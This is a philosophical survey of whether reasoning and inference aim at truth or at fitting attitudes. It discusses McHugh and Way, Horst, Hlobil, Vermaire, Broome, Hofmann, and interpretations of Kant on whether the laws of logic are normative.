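McHugh and Way propose fitting attitudes instead. A belief is fitting when it is true. Fear of an onrushing tiger is fitting, while fear of an onrushing kitten is not. An intention is fitting when the action is worth choosing, or, on the simpler version they use for illustration, when it is permissible. They then define good reasoning in terms of preserving this property:

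A pattern of reasoning from attitudes P₁, …, Pₙ to an attitude C is good if and only if, other things being equal, C is fitting when P₁, …, Pₙ are fitting. The pattern is good because it meets this condition.

Truth-preservation is the special case in which all the attitudes are beliefs and there are no exceptions. The definition also covers the trip to the shop, because if it is permissible to get beer, and going to the shop is necessary for getting it, then it is permissible to go to the shop. And it allows for good reasoning from bad starting points. In an example from Bernard Williams, a man wants gin and mistakes the petrol in his glass for gin. He reasons well in forming the intention to take a sip, because that intention would have been fitting if his belief had been true.

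The phrase "other things being equal" allows the step from "she told me that p" to "p" to count as good reasoning. McHugh and Way interpret it as a claim about what normally happens, which may differ from what usually happens. A match normally lights when struck, even if most of the matches in the world are wet. Testimony is normally reliable because its purpose is to pass on information, but the testimony of a known liar is not. By contrast, a coin that has just come up heads does not normally come up tails on the next toss, so the gambler's fallacy is bad reasoning.

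If reasoning aims at fitting attitudes, its norms require only steps that preserve fittingness because people cannot tell at a glance which of their beliefs are true. "Believe the truth" would be useless advice to someone wondering where Mara is. That person has to start from existing beliefs and take steps that normally lead from truths to further truths. On this view, the aim supplies the link between logic and reasoning that Harman found missing.

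### House-building and chess

The aim of chess is to checkmate the opponent, and this makes some moves better than others. But a parent who is trying to lose to a child is still playing chess. The conventions of the game define winning, and anyone who plays accepts that standard, whether or not they try to meet it. By contrast, someone who stacks bricks with no thought of providing shelter is not building a house, even if the pile happens to keep the rain off.

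McHugh and Way think that reasoning resembles house-building. No convention makes it a mistake to infer that someone is in Lisbon from the fact that she is in Portugal, so they conclude that reasoning itself must have an aim. They also observe that people who reason cannot be indifferent to whether they are doing it well, and that someone who asks herself a question, such as whether the shop is open, is plainly trying to reach the right answer. Finally, they note that reasoning, unlike drifting thought, has a direction, which suggests that some aim determines where it goes and where it stops.

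Ruling out convention is not enough to establish the comparison. A heart's standard comes from natural selection, as McHugh and Way note, and Simion would say the same about our cognitive capacities. Direction doesn't show what the aim is either, since someone rehearsing an excuse also has a direction. The claim about indifference is stronger. The blackjack player Jeff can double his bet while trying to lose, but it is hard to imagine someone working out where Mara is while trying to get it wrong, because anyone who worked it out would already believe the right answer.

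The theory allows for bias as long as it is inadvertent, so it can accommodate the apparent counterexample of Alexei, who wants to save his marriage and persuades himself that his wife is faithful. If he dwells on the evidence in her favour until it seems conclusive to him, he is still trying to get things right, though his wishes distort the attempt. But he could not knowingly reason from "it would save my marriage" to "she is faithful".

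The psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue, partly from evidence of systematic bias, that the main function of reasoning is to exchange arguments with other people. McHugh and Way interpret this as a claim about why human reasoning evolved. Beings with a different past, who had never argued with anyone, could still reason. They add that if persuasion determined what counts as good reasoning, it would be hard to explain why a persuasive fallacy is still a fallacy.

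### Following a rule without working it out

People often pursue an aim by working out what would achieve it. Reasoning cannot always pursue its aim this way, because each piece of reasoning would then require another. McHugh and Way answer that a person can respond to something without having a belief about it. Someone who reasons by modus ponens responds to the fact that this pattern preserves truth, but she does not use that fact as a premise. Their account therefore avoids the regress in Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", in which Achilles has to keep adding premises to justify a single inference.

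They describe the reasoner as following a General Rule: "In revising your attitudes, get fitting attitudes and not unfitting ones!" The rule does not require anyone to collect as many true beliefs as possible, so Harman's trivial consequences are not a problem for it. It also does not require anyone to revise their attitudes. Kelly can ignore the question of Russell's handedness, but if he does reason about it, the rule applies to him.

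Following a rule is different from complying with it. In an example from Paul Boghossian, someone follows the rule of answering any email that needs an answer as soon as it arrives. If she overlooks one, she has failed at something she was trying to do. Someone who never adopted the rule may also leave the email unanswered, but he has not failed in the same way. On this view, a bad reasoner is like the person who overlooks an email. Her thinking counts as reasoning because she is trying to get fitting attitudes, even though she fails.

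The evidence that people follow the General Rule comes from their higher-order dispositions, their tendencies to change or override other tendencies. Someone may habitually infer that a person is in Lisbon from the fact that he is in Portugal. If a friend mentions Porto, she will stop, at least while she has Porto in mind. People override good habits as well. A man who normally believes what he hears does not believe Joe, because he knows that Joe is a liar. He normally keeps his promises, but he will miss a promised lunch with Jenny if going would mean leaving someone to die. And if his beliefs entail something he finds wildly improbable, he may give up one of them instead of accepting the conclusion. McHugh and Way think that we would not recognise someone as reasoning if he followed modus ponens wherever it led, even to propositions he was certain were false.

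### The older claim that belief aims at truth

Philosophers had long attributed a similar aim to belief. In the 1970s, Williams wrote that beliefs aim at truth, and used this to explain why nobody can simply decide to believe something. David Velleman used this aim to distinguish believing something from imagining or assuming it. Nishi Shah pointed out that when someone considers whether to believe that it is raining, the question immediately becomes whether it is raining. But Wedgwood observed that beliefs do not literally aim at anything, and he interpreted the claim that they aim at truth as the norm that a belief is correct only if it is true.

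McHugh and Way attribute the aim to the reasoning that leads to a belief. This explains why people rely mainly on evidence when they deliberate, while allowing that wishes and fears can affect their beliefs at other times.

McHugh and Way argue that reasoning from a supposition also has the aim, though it might seem not to. A mathematician who hopes to prove that there is no largest prime number supposes that there is one and deliberately derives a contradiction. On their account, she does not believe what she supposes, but each step has to be right about the supposed situation. At the end she drops the supposition and forms a belief about how things really are.

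### Why sugar has no aim

David Horst, in *How Reasoning Aims at Truth* (2021), agrees that reasoning aims at truth but rejects the usual explanations of how it does so. The simplest is that the reasoner intends to believe the truth, just as a woman who crosses the street to go to the store intends to go there. But to carry out an intention to believe the truth, the reasoner has to find out what is true given her evidence. This is itself reasoning aimed at truth, so the explanation is circular.

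McHugh and Way avoid the circle by appealing to dispositions. Horst answers that sugar has a disposition to dissolve in water without aiming at anything. Broome had required the reasoner to be ready to check and correct her inferences, which sugar cannot do. But checking must aim at truth, or it is only one more disposition. Horst thinks that higher-order dispositions face the same problem.

Appealing to rules does not help him either. He accepts that anyone who follows a rule has an aim, but most philosophers who discuss rule-following explain it in terms of dispositions, which raises the same problem as the sugar example.

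Horst sets two conditions for aiming at something. The aim must provide a standard for judging what the person does, and it must explain why she does it. If a climber aims to reach the summit of Everest, we can judge her actions by whether they bring her closer to the summit, and her aim explains why she went to Nepal.

A power, in his sense, is a capacity we identify by what it does when nothing interferes. Some flowers have the power to track the sun, so if a strong wind blows one about, it is tracking the sun poorly. Even sugar's power to dissolve provides a modest standard of this kind. But sugar does not put itself in water, so its power does not fully explain why it dissolves.

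Horst argues that the power to reason needs no such outside trigger. When a person infers Q from P, her belief that P triggers the inference, and he holds that believing and reasoning are exercises of a single power. Someone who could not see that if tomatoes are red, they are coloured would hardly count as believing that they are red. The power therefore explains its own exercises, and he calls it self-actualizing. Since its standard is truth, he concludes that reasoning aims at truth. He denies that the power ever has to start from nothing, because people acquire it by using it, as Aristotle said one learns to play the harp by playing the harp.

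The account depends heavily on the claim about a single power, which Horst supports but does not fully defend. Perception is a difficulty because when Mara looks out of the window, seeing the rain prompts her belief that it is raining, and it is controversial whether seeing already involves the power to reason. Fire is another difficulty because the heat that sets a log burning can come from another burning log, yet a forest fire does not aim at anything. Horst could reply that wood can burn before any of it has done so, whereas nobody can reason before they have believed or reasoned about something, but it isn't clear why that difference should matter to whether something has an aim. His own definition also requires the aim to explain what a person does, and he has shown at most that a power with truth as its standard explains it.

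### Steps that preserve fittingness without being good

Other critics question the standard the aim is supposed to provide. John Brunero argues in *Fittingness and Good Reasoning* that some transitions preserve fittingness but are not good reasoning. The step from "grass is green" to "79 is prime" seems to be an example.

McHugh and Way had already discussed this step. They reply that a good pattern of reasoning must preserve fittingness because of some relationship between its starting point and its conclusion, whereas this step preserves it only because 79 is necessarily prime. They also argue that this requirement follows from the aim of reasoning. A rule such as "believe a necessary truth" could not guide anyone who did not already know which truths were necessary.

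The restriction is too weak, however, to exclude the step from "grass is green" to "grass is green and 79 is prime", because this conclusion depends partly on the premise. McHugh and Way later required instead that a person be able to follow the pattern competently when forming a new attitude. They had previously accepted the leap from the axioms of arithmetic to Fermat's Last Theorem as a good pattern that nobody could follow competently, but under the later condition it is not a good pattern for us.

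Intentions raise a different problem. If an intention is fitting when the action is permissible, then reasoning from an intention to the belief that the action is permissible preserves fittingness. A burglar could therefore reason from his intention to rob a house to the belief that robbing it is permissible. McHugh and Way accept that this is good reasoning, though it starts from an unfitting intention. They distinguish it from reasoning to the same conclusion from the belief "I am going to rob the house", which would be bad because the fact that someone will do something doesn't make it permissible. The distinction is coherent, but it is hard to believe that the burglar's only mistake is in his intention and that there is none in his reasoning.

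Cases like these are a bigger problem for the definition of good reasoning than for the claim that reasoning has an aim. McHugh and Way say that someone who prefers a different aim can still accept their overall approach. But if the aim of fitting attitudes needs further conditions to separate good steps from bad ones, it supplies only part of the standard for good reasoning, and step 3 holds only for that part.

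### Inferring what one thinks does not follow

Suppose someone thinks, "She is in Portugal, so she is in Lisbon, but her being in Portugal does not support her being in Lisbon." Hlobil (2018), in *Goodness-Fixing Isn't Good Enough*, calls such a thought absurd, which is worse than irrational. Nobody can consciously think it without noticing that its parts clash, whereas a gambler can commit the gambler's fallacy without noticing anything wrong.

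Boghossian uses his Taking Condition to explain what is wrong with inferring a conclusion while denying that the premises support it. Under this condition, a person infers something only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion because of that. She therefore contradicts herself if she denies the support. McHugh and Way reject the condition if "taking" means believing, because that leads to a regress. They argue instead that she aims at true belief but pursues it by a means she considers unreliable.

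Hlobil asks whether an aim, as they understand it, can explain the clash. On his reconstruction of their account, a person aims at A in doing something if what she does manifests a disposition D₁, and a higher-order disposition D₂ tends to change D₁ so that it leads to A. He points out that vision works like this too. When someone puts on glasses that turn everything upside down, her visual experience is wrong at first but corrects itself after several days. Yet in the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even to people who have measured them. Someone can see the lines as unequal and believe that they are equal without absurdity.

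Hlobil rejects the obvious reply that reasoning, unlike seeing, is something a person does actively and consciously. McHugh and Way hold that reasoning is active because it has an aim, so calling it active adds nothing to saying that it has one. Consciousness does not help, because people can be fully aware that they are experiencing an illusion. It also doesn't help that beliefs about which dispositions are good can gradually change those dispositions. It is not absurd for a mathematics student to still have the intuition that there are more whole numbers than even numbers after learning that this is false.

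Rule-following looks more promising, since it does seem absurd to follow a rule while believing that one should not. But when Hlobil follows certain rules to file his taxes correctly, he thinks of what he is doing as a way to achieve that aim. If following a rule for the sake of an aim always involves such a thought, then appealing to rule-following reintroduces the Taking Condition.

McHugh and Way could insist that someone who knowingly draws a conclusion she thinks does not follow isn't reasoning at all. They say something similar about a person who keeps using a pattern she recognises as fallacious. This would make the thought about Lisbon impossible instead of absurd, but Hlobil says his argument applies either way, since dispositions would have to explain the impossibility. They could also say that an account of reasoning only has to explain why the thought is irrational. Hlobil anticipates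 this reply and answers that they would then need to argue that the absurdity needs no explanation.

Other philosophers have tried to account for the reasoner's own view of her evidence. Markos Valaris argues in *What Reasoning Might Be* that reasoning must reflect this view and that rule-following seems ill-suited to this. Horst suggests that if believing and inferring are exercises of one power, an inference can express what a person thinks the evidence supports without requiring a further belief about what it supports. He only sketches the idea, but it would avoid the regress.

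Hlobil shows that self-correcting dispositions are not enough to distinguish reasoning from vision, which most people would say has a function but not an aim. This does not show that reasoning lacks an aim. But if McHugh and Way rely on dispositions alone, their "aim" is hard to distinguish from a function, and if they mean something more, they still have to explain how the aim guides a thinker who has no belief about it.

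### The goal that would follow

If this view is right, the goal in steps 2 and 3 is a constitutive aim, which every reasoner has. Wrenn's version of step 3 allows the goal to belong to nobody in particular, so this view supports a stronger version.

The aim lasts only as long as the reasoning does, and the person need not value it for its own sake. A burglar working out which window is unlocked is trying to find the truth about the windows, but only so that he can get in. The aim also doesn't give anyone a reason to start reasoning, or to reason instead of doing something slightly different. David Enoch has raised this objection against constitutive aims in general.

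On the version in terms of fitting attitudes, however, the burglar is committed to more than truth. When he reasons about whether to rob the house, he is supposed to be aiming at a decision worth making, not just one that gets him what he wants. McHugh and Way leave open which decisions are worth making.

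## The view that inference has no aim

In *Judgment's aimless heart*, Vermaire (2024) holds that inquiry can have an aim but inference has none. Suppose a burglar is trying the windows of a house to find out which one is unlocked. He sees a curtain stirring and concludes that the kitchen window is open. On Vermaire's view, he may have looked at the curtain in order to find out the truth, but he did not draw the conclusion in order to believe the truth.

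Vermaire's own example is his friend Winifred. At 5:04 one afternoon he asked her whether she could pick up some gin for his dinner party, and she had no opinion. She stopped to think, remembered that it was Sunday and that local shops don't sell liquor on Sundays, and concluded that she couldn't buy gin that day. Vermaire is concerned only with the last step, in which she went from having no belief about the gin to having one. He calls this step the inference. His argument has two premises, which in plainer words are:

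- *The doxastic constraint* ("doxastic" means to do with belief). If someone rationally does one thing with the aim of doing another, she acts on a belief, or a similar state, that represents the first as a means to the second.
- *The means-end gap.* When someone infers p, she does not do so on the basis of a state that represents believing p as a means to believing the truth.

It follows that she does not rationally aim, in inferring p, at believing the truth.

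This conclusion matters because philosophers have used the aim of truth to explain why nobody can believe things at will, why false beliefs are incorrect and why evidence makes beliefs rational. For example, if Winifred is trying to believe the truth, following her evidence is just a sensible way to do it. Vermaire suspects that the aim is attractive more because of these explanations than because of anything we notice when we reason.

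### Raising a hand at an auction

Vermaire defends the doxastic constraint with the example of someone who raises her hand at an auction in order to bid. She also contracts a shoulder muscle and stirs the air. She would have done neither if she had not wanted to bid, but they are not her means of bidding. He argues that raising her hand is her means because she does it believing that it will place a bid.

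A woman who raises her hand at an auction to bid is trying to bid even if the auctioneer accepts only written bids and her gesture achieves nothing. If her long-lost twin is in the room and looking her way, raising her hand is an excellent way to find him, but she is not trying to do so, because she does not know he is there. Even knowing that an action would achieve something she wants does not make that her aim. She may know that raising her arm burns calories, and want to burn some, without raising it for that reason.

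The constraint is weaker than it first appears, because the state may be a belief, a degree of confidence or just an impression, and the person need not be aware of it. A quarterback who throws a desperate last pass can aim to win as long as he thinks the pass has some chance of working. Sometimes it is unclear whether a driver fastens his seat belt because he thinks it will protect him or just out of habit, and then it is equally unclear whether he is aiming at safety. Vermaire counts this as support for the constraint.

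He applies it only to aims that people themselves have. A gallbladder releases bile to aid digestion, and some houseplants turn towards the light, though neither has beliefs. He allows that natural selection may have given human judgments a function in the same way. But philosophers wanted the aim of truth to explain what it is rational for a person to believe, and he thinks only the person's own aims could explain that.

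### A moment too late

Winifred's premises are about the day of the week and the habits of shops, not her beliefs. Similarly, someone who sees her mother's car in the drive and concludes that her mother is still at home reasons from the car's presence, not from the thought that her belief would be true.

Vermaire argues that Winifred's inference could not be guided, even in the background, by the thought that believing "I can't buy gin today" is a way of believing the truth. To have that thought, she must already think that she can't buy gin today, which is the conclusion she has yet to reach. Once she has reached it, the thought comes too late to guide her inference.

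Suppose she somehow had the thought first. She must have formed it that afternoon from what she knew about the shops. If she formed it in order to believe the truth, she needed an earlier thought about that one, and so on without end, as in Lewis Carroll's story of the Tortoise. So at some point she must take a step without aiming at the truth.

Giving Winifred a more general belief, such as that whatever follows from her beliefs by modus ponens is likely to be true, does not help, because she still has to apply it to the gin, which is another step of the same kind. Replacing the belief with a weaker state does not help either. Vermaire considers whether Winifred was 1/7 confident all along that believing she couldn't buy gin would be believing the truth, since she can't buy it one day in seven. But she would then have been 6/7 confident that the opposite belief was true, so this could hardly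 explain her conclusion.

Any state that could fill the gap has the same features that the aim was supposed to explain. Winifred cannot decide at will to believe that a certain belief would be true. She needs evidence that it would be, and she would be mistaken if it weren't. Adding the state therefore raises the same problem again.

One odd consequence is that it is harder to aim at truth in an inference than to aim at money. If a billionaire offered a fortune to anyone who believed in an afterlife, someone with no view on the matter could see that the belief would make her rich. But she could not see it as a means to believing the truth unless she already thought there was an afterlife.

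### Whether a tendency can be an aim

McHugh and Way would reject the doxastic constraint, because they think a reasoner's dispositions are enough to give her an aim. Vermaire replies that he is disposed to become drowsy when he inhales chloroform, but he isn't aiming at drowsiness. He still wouldn't be aiming at it if he gradually became more sensitive to chloroform, so that his drowsiness tracked it more reliably. He also points out that McHugh and Way describe a reasoner who "sees" that a rule does not preserve truth and stops using it. She does seem to be pursuing the truth, but only because she now has a view about whether the rule leads to it, which is what the constraint requires.

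The chloroform example doesn't quite match McHugh and Way's case of a person who abandons a habitual inference when it would mislead her, because someone who becomes more sensitive to a drug isn't correcting a mistake. Hlobil's example of the upside-down glasses supports Vermaire better, since vision corrects itself without anyone trying to correct it.

Horst appeals instead to a power that fully explains its own exercises. Vermaire answers that even intentions, the clearest examples of aims, do not give full explanations. The intention to climb Everest does not explain why the climber formed it or how he knew to fly to Nepal. If aims must explain fully, intentions are not aims, but if a partial explanation is enough, ordinary dispositions may also qualify. Vermaire also doubts that reasoning could fully explain itself. When someone sees a chipmunk and infers that there is a mammal in front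 of her, the explanation must include the chipmunk.

Vermaire also argues that tendencies could not provide the promised explanations even if we called them aims. People's tendency to believe what is true often fails, so it does not explain why they cannot set truth aside on purpose. And a tendency to become drowsy sets no standard that anyone ought to meet. This argument is less convincing. Belief may be outside our direct control in the way digestion is, and we don't explain why people can't stop digesting at will by saying they have an aim they cannot give up. A function may also set a standard of correctness, as Simion thinks, and Vermaire has allowed that judgments may have functions. He can still object that a function has no rational authority over the person, but that is a dispute about how much authority the norms have in the first place.

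A constitutive-aim theorist could instead accept the constraint and describe what the reasoner does differently. A walker in thick fog can try to reach the top of a hill by always going upwards, without knowing where the top is. Perhaps Winifred likewise aims at truth by believing whatever her evidence supports, with no prior view about gin. But the walker also has to notice that the next step goes upwards, which she can do before taking it, whereas Winifred has usually accepted the conclusion by the time she notices that her evidence supports it.

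There are exceptions, such as a nervous passenger who recognises that the evidence shows the flight to be safe but still does not believe that it is. If she then talks herself into believing it, she may be doing so in order to believe the truth. Vermaire's reply to a similar proposal of Boghossian's applies here too. The passenger must have formed her view of the evidence, and at some point in forming it she was not guided by a view about what the evidence supported. So Vermaire's argument still holds, at least against the claim that every inference has an aim in the sense that the constraint defines.

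*Another Defence of Owens's Exclusivity Objection to Beliefs Having Aims* (Noordhof and Sullivan-Bissett 2017) defends David Owens's objection that people can weigh one aim against another, but cannot do this with the supposed aim of belief. A bidder can decide that a painting is not worth the money, but a husband, Alexei, cannot settle whether his wife is faithful by weighing the truth against his marriage. Steglich-Petersen replied that people can weigh the aim of belief in other contexts of deliberation, though Noordhof and Sullivan-Bissett think his reply fails. Alexei can weigh his marriage against the truth when he decides whether to read his wife's letters, but then he is deciding whether to investigate rather than what to believe.

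*A Limitation on the Agency Involved in Judgment* offers a consideration on the other side. Someone may tell herself "it wasn't my fault" to feel better, even though she knows it was. She does not seem to be making a judgment, and a natural explanation is that she has the wrong aim. But Vermaire can give a simpler explanation, that the person does not believe what she is telling herself.

### Finding out and concluding

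Vermaire insists that people do aim at the truth when they inquire. A reporter meets a source because she thinks it will help her find out how much the governor knew about corruption, and she can think this without having a view about how much he knew. A student cross-multiplies because he thinks it will lead to the right answer. Winifred was pursuing the truth when she asked herself about the gin, tried to remember the shops' hours and checked that it was Sunday. Vermaire thinks philosophers have mistaken the aim of these activities for the aim of inference itself, because the activities almost always accompany an inference.

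Inference resembles falling asleep in one respect. People draw the curtains and lie down in order to sleep, but falling asleep is not another thing they do for that purpose. Unlike ways of falling asleep, inferences can be good or bad, so we still need to know where the standard for judging them comes from.

The standard for good inference is unlikely to come from the aim of inquiry, because people also infer things without inquiring. When a colleague shouts that the character Lucia dies, Max may immediately conclude that she won't be in the next series, even though he was trying not to think about it. His conclusion may or may not follow from what he heard, just as if he had asked.

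The norms of inquiry, which Jane Friedman calls "zetetic" in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, can conflict with epistemic norms. In her example, someone who wants to know how many windows the Chrysler Building has must keep counting, and so must ignore many other conclusions she could draw from what she sees and hears.

Philosophers also disagree about what inquiry aims at. As Weatherson (2024) explains in *Inquiry*, Jane Friedman thinks that inquiring involves a questioning attitude and believing involves treating the question as settled, so it is incoherent to do both at once. Weatherson disagrees, because he thinks people can sensibly inquire into what they already know. Suppose Florian has good reason to trust his best coffee scales but wants to check them. He has to use another set, even a less accurate one, because weighing the beans again on the same scales would not reveal a fault.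 Another person has learned from someone she trusts that eating meat is wrong, and inquires to understand why. If these people already have the truth, they must be after something else, such as a belief that would have changed if things had been different, or an explanation.

In *Intentions and Inquiry* (2024), Daniel Friedman defines an inquirer as someone who acts on an intention to answer a question. This includes a disenchanted scientist who runs experiments on a question she isn't curious about, but not a detective who only pretends to investigate a murder he committed. The inquirer intends to settle on an answer, but whether she seeks belief, knowledge or understanding depends on her plan. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, David Thorstad denies that inquiry has any constitutive aim. Vermaire doesn't have to settle this, since his argument requires only that inquirers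 often want the truth and can act on that wish.

### Broome's requirements

If inferences have no aim, something else has to explain why it is a mistake to infer that Mara is in Lisbon from the fact that she is in Portugal. Broome's answer is that good reasoning brings a person into line with the requirements of rationality. These concern how someone's attitudes fit together. One of them might be that anyone who believes p, and believes that if p then q, also believes q. McHugh states a simple version of the view:

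Moving from attitudes P₁, …, Pₙ to an attitude C is good reasoning if and only if, and because, rationality requires that if you have P₁, …, Pₙ, you have C.

This definition does not refer to a goal. A requirement of coherence could apply to someone who does not want to be coherent, even if one adds that reasoning aims at coherence.

The standard objection to explaining good reasoning by rational requirements concerns disjunction introduction, the step from "p" to "p or q". The step is good reasoning, but nobody is irrational for failing to believe "Vienna is the capital of Austria or Stalin was a lizard", so there is no requirement to believe "p or q" whenever one believes "p". Broome suggests limiting such requirements to questions that the person cares about. But McHugh points out that modus ponens is good reasoning even for someone who doesn't care whether q. Under Broome's limit, that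 person violated no requirement before drawing the conclusion, so coming to satisfy one cannot be what makes the reasoning good.

Testimony is also a problem, because believing what someone says is often good reasoning, but rationality does not require it, even with McHugh and Way's proviso that other things are equal.

### Reasons and bad starting points

The other main proposal relies on normative reasons, which are considerations that count in favour of an attitude. McHugh's simple version is:

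Moving from P₁, …, Pₙ to C is good reasoning if and only if, and because, the contents of the beliefs among P₁, …, Pₙ are reasons for C.

Winifred's reasons to believe that she can't buy gin are that it is Sunday and that shops don't sell liquor on Sundays. This proposal avoids both problems with Broome's. People do not have to draw every conclusion they have some reason to draw, and a reason to believe a speaker can be outweighed by the fact that he often lies. The proposal also explains what is wrong with the step from "grass is green" to "79 is prime", since the colour of grass is no reason to believe that 79 is prime.

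The account has difficulty with reasoning from bad starting points. Suppose that Winifred is wrong about the day because it is really Saturday. On the usual view a falsehood is not a reason for anything, so she would be reasoning badly, though she takes the same step as she would if she were right. One could say instead that her premises need only be reasons *if true*. But suppose Jim wants to catch the first train as part of a wicked plan. He is right that he must get up early to catch it, and he reasons well in deciding to, yet he may have no reason to get up early. One could also require that his intention be appropriate. But "I promised to do it" may be true and still be no reason to do it if someone extracted the promise by force.

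Hofmann (2024), in *The norm of reasoning*, accepts the awkward result about Winifred. He holds that reasoning to a conclusion is correct if and only if, and because, holding that conclusion is a proper and adequate response to a sufficient normative reason for it. "Adequate" means the person's confidence matches the strength of the reason, and "proper" means she did not reach the conclusion by a bad rule that happened to give the right answer. The norm is constitutive, meaning all reasoning is subject to it simply because it is reasoning. Someone who violates it is still reasoning, but incorrectly.

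Hofmann compares correct reasoning to a sound argument, which is valid and has true premises. On his view, Winifred's reasoning on the Saturday is therefore incorrect, but it may deserve secondary credit, because it may manifest a competence that would have given her a justified belief in better conditions. This does not quite solve the problem. Someone who is usually hopeless at logic might once draw a conclusion that does follow from a false belief. He has no competence to give him credit for, but the step itself is good. To say so, we need a norm for the transition alone, and Hofmann's norm covers the starting points and the transition together.

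He supports the norm by pointing out that the attitudes people can reason to seem to be the ones they can hold for reasons. These include beliefs, intentions and perhaps fear, as when someone fears a dog she knows is dangerous. Nobody can reason to a pain, just as an archer can't shoot the number five itself, only a target with "five" written on it. The norm also covers reasoning that follows no interesting pattern, as when Hofmann hears soft knocking and scratching at the door and concludes that his cat wants to come in.

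### Step 2 without a goal

Hofmann sometimes writes that reasoning "aims" at responding to reasons, but he explains that he means only that a norm governs what the reasoner does, not that she intends to respond to reasons. If that is all a goal is, step 2 is close to a truism. But if a goal has to be something the reasoner pursues, either his norm or Broome's, if roughly right, is a counterexample to step 2. The objections to Hofmann and Broome show that their accounts count some good steps as bad, and one could correct that by changing which steps the accounts count as good, without adding a goal. *What Does Belief Have to Do with Truth?* makes the related proposal that evidence of truth constrains belief without giving it an aim.

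A defender of step 2 can reply that stating a norm is easier than explaining why anyone should take it seriously. Someone could state a rule that people should draw the opposite conclusion on Tuesdays, and a goal of truth would explain why that rule is silly. But one could then ask why truth should be the goal, so a defender of reasons may fairly say that explanation has to stop somewhere and that it stops with reasons. Kelly's example of Russell's left-handedness supports this view. Vermaire suggests something similar at the end of his paper, where he thinks that theoretical reasoning is about how things are and that evidence bears on this question directly, independently of our aims.

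Reasoning may still have a goal in the sense of a function. Hofmann's best guess is that his norm comes from the function of our reasoning capacities, which is to produce beliefs and intentions held for sufficient reasons. Steps 2 and 3 could then hold in the same sense as on Simion's account, and Vermaire's argument would not count against them. Winifred did want the truth about the gin, because she wanted to help a friend with his party. That explains why she thought about the shops, but not why her premises supported her conclusion, since they would have supported it just as well if she had been hoping for an excuse not to go.

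## Kant on whether the laws of logic tell us how to think

Hofmann thinks that reasoning is subject to a norm simply because it is reasoning. Some philosophers find a similar idea about logic in Kant. Others think he took the laws of logic to be commands, and still others think he took them to describe what thinking is, in which case nobody can break them. The dispute matters for step 2 because if people are subject to the norms of logic simply by thinking, their inferences can be good or bad whether or not they have a goal.

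### Logic without psychology

Lu-Adler (2017), in *Kant and the Normativity of Logic*, points out that Kant used the word "logic" for several subjects. In the broadest sense, logic is the science of the rules of the understanding, the capacity to form concepts, make judgments and draw inferences. Some of these rules concern only one kind of object, such as physical things, while general logic covers thinking about anything. Its applied part studies how people think under psychological conditions such as prejudice and haste, and its pure part leaves out psychology.

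The dispute is mainly about pure general logic. This subject also ignores where our ideas come from and whether anything in the world corresponds to them, so the same rules apply to reasoning about unicorns and about horses. It includes the principle of contradiction, modus ponens and the valid forms of syllogism (an argument that draws a conclusion from two premises). Kant thought that Aristotle had already finished the subject, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immanuel Kant*. Nunez (2024), in *The Formality of Kant's Logic and Consciousness of Logical Laws*, describes the task of pure general logic as working out what thinking itself is.

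In 1800 Benjamin Jäsche published a logic handbook that he had compiled at Kant's request, largely from Kant's notes. According to the handbook, the question in logic is "not how we do think, but how we ought to think". But in the Vienna Logic, a set of lecture notes from the 1790s, Kant says that in logic "one must think as if one had no will", because logic is a science of thinking and not of willing. The two remarks are hard to reconcile, because we normally tell people what they ought to do only if they could do otherwise, and a being with no will does not choose between options.

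Lu-Adler thinks Kant uses "ought" to keep psychology out of logic. John Locke had argued that many people reason well without knowing how to construct a syllogism. Leibniz replied that they use the rules without noticing. Both were describing how minds work, but Kant wanted to know what entitles a rule to serve as a standard for everyone's thinking, and observing how people think could not settle that.

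Frege later identified two senses of "law" that help distinguish the interpretations of Kant. MacFarlane's *Is Logic a Normative Discipline?* quotes Frege on moral and civil laws, which prescribe what people ought to do and which people sometimes break. Laws of nature describe what happens. If the laws of logic were like laws of nature, it would be hard to see how anyone could make a logical mistake.

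Nunez (2021), in *Kant, Frege, and the Normativity of Logic*, takes an example of such a mistake from the Vienna Logic. The respondent in a formal debate is the person who defends a thesis. Suppose that a spectator reasons:

- All Englishmen are men.
- The respondent is a man.
- So the respondent is an Englishman.

The spectator makes the same mistake as someone who infers that Mara is in Lisbon from the fact that she is in Portugal.

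### The laws as commands

On the most common interpretation of Kant, the laws of logic are norms for thinking well, and some of its defenders treat them as imperatives. Hanna calls logic a moral science and holds that it tells people how they ought to reason in all possible circumstances. On this view, the spectator is still thinking, but badly, just as a driver who breaks the speed limit is still driving, but badly.

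However, a driver can decide to speed, whereas the spectator did not decide to draw an inference he knew was invalid, and it is hard to imagine how he could have. Lu-Adler argues that people can instead control whether they accept a conclusion before checking the reasoning. Kant held that the understanding never errs by itself, but that outside influences can lead us to mistake a bad reason for a good one. For example, the spectator may have trusted the argument because a famous debater made it.

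Lu-Adler draws from this an "Imperative of Judgment", which forbids holding anything true without being certain that it is. The spectator violates it by rushing, and would have done so even if the inference had been valid. Taken literally, the rule is too strict, since it would forbid us to believe most of what honest people tell us. It is also a command to be careful, and it relies on applied logic to explain why people need one. Lu-Adler thinks pure logic supplies only what she calls evaluative norms, which are standards for assessing a thought. Her interpretation is normative, but it is very different from Hanna's.

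### The laws as a description of thinking

Tolley (2006), in *Kant on the Nature of Logical Laws*, argues that for Kant the laws of logic are not norms at all. He sets three conditions for a law to be a norm:

- Those who are subject to it can comply with it and can also violate it.
- They are still the kind of thing that is subject to it when they violate it.
- It stays in force even if nobody complies.

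Traffic laws meet all three conditions. A driver who speeds is still a driver, and the limit would apply even if everyone ignored it. But stones cannot violate the laws that define what a stone is, because anything that did not fit those laws would fail to be a stone, rather than being a bad one.

Kant thought that the same law could be a norm for some beings and not for others. The moral law is a norm for humans because our inclinations can lead us to choose against it. A being with a holy will, such as God, could not will anything contrary to it. Kant wrote that "ought" is out of place for such a being, and on Tolley's interpretation the law describes how that being wills.

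Tolley thinks the understanding is like a holy will. Pure general logic considers it in isolation, without inclinations that could lead it astray, and Kant criticised Georg Meier, whose logic textbook he used, for including material about the will. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant wrote that no use of the understanding takes place without the rules of general logic. In a 1790 polemic against the philosopher Eberhard, he wrote that whatever conflicts with the principle of contradiction is nothing, "not even a thought".

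On this view the spectator had three thoughts in a row, perhaps because one reminded him of the next, and mistook the sequence for an inference. Kant called this kind of appearance "logical illusion", the mere imitation of the form of reason. The spectator drew no inference, not even a bad one. His mistake is a false judgment about what he has just done, which can be false without breaking any law of logic.

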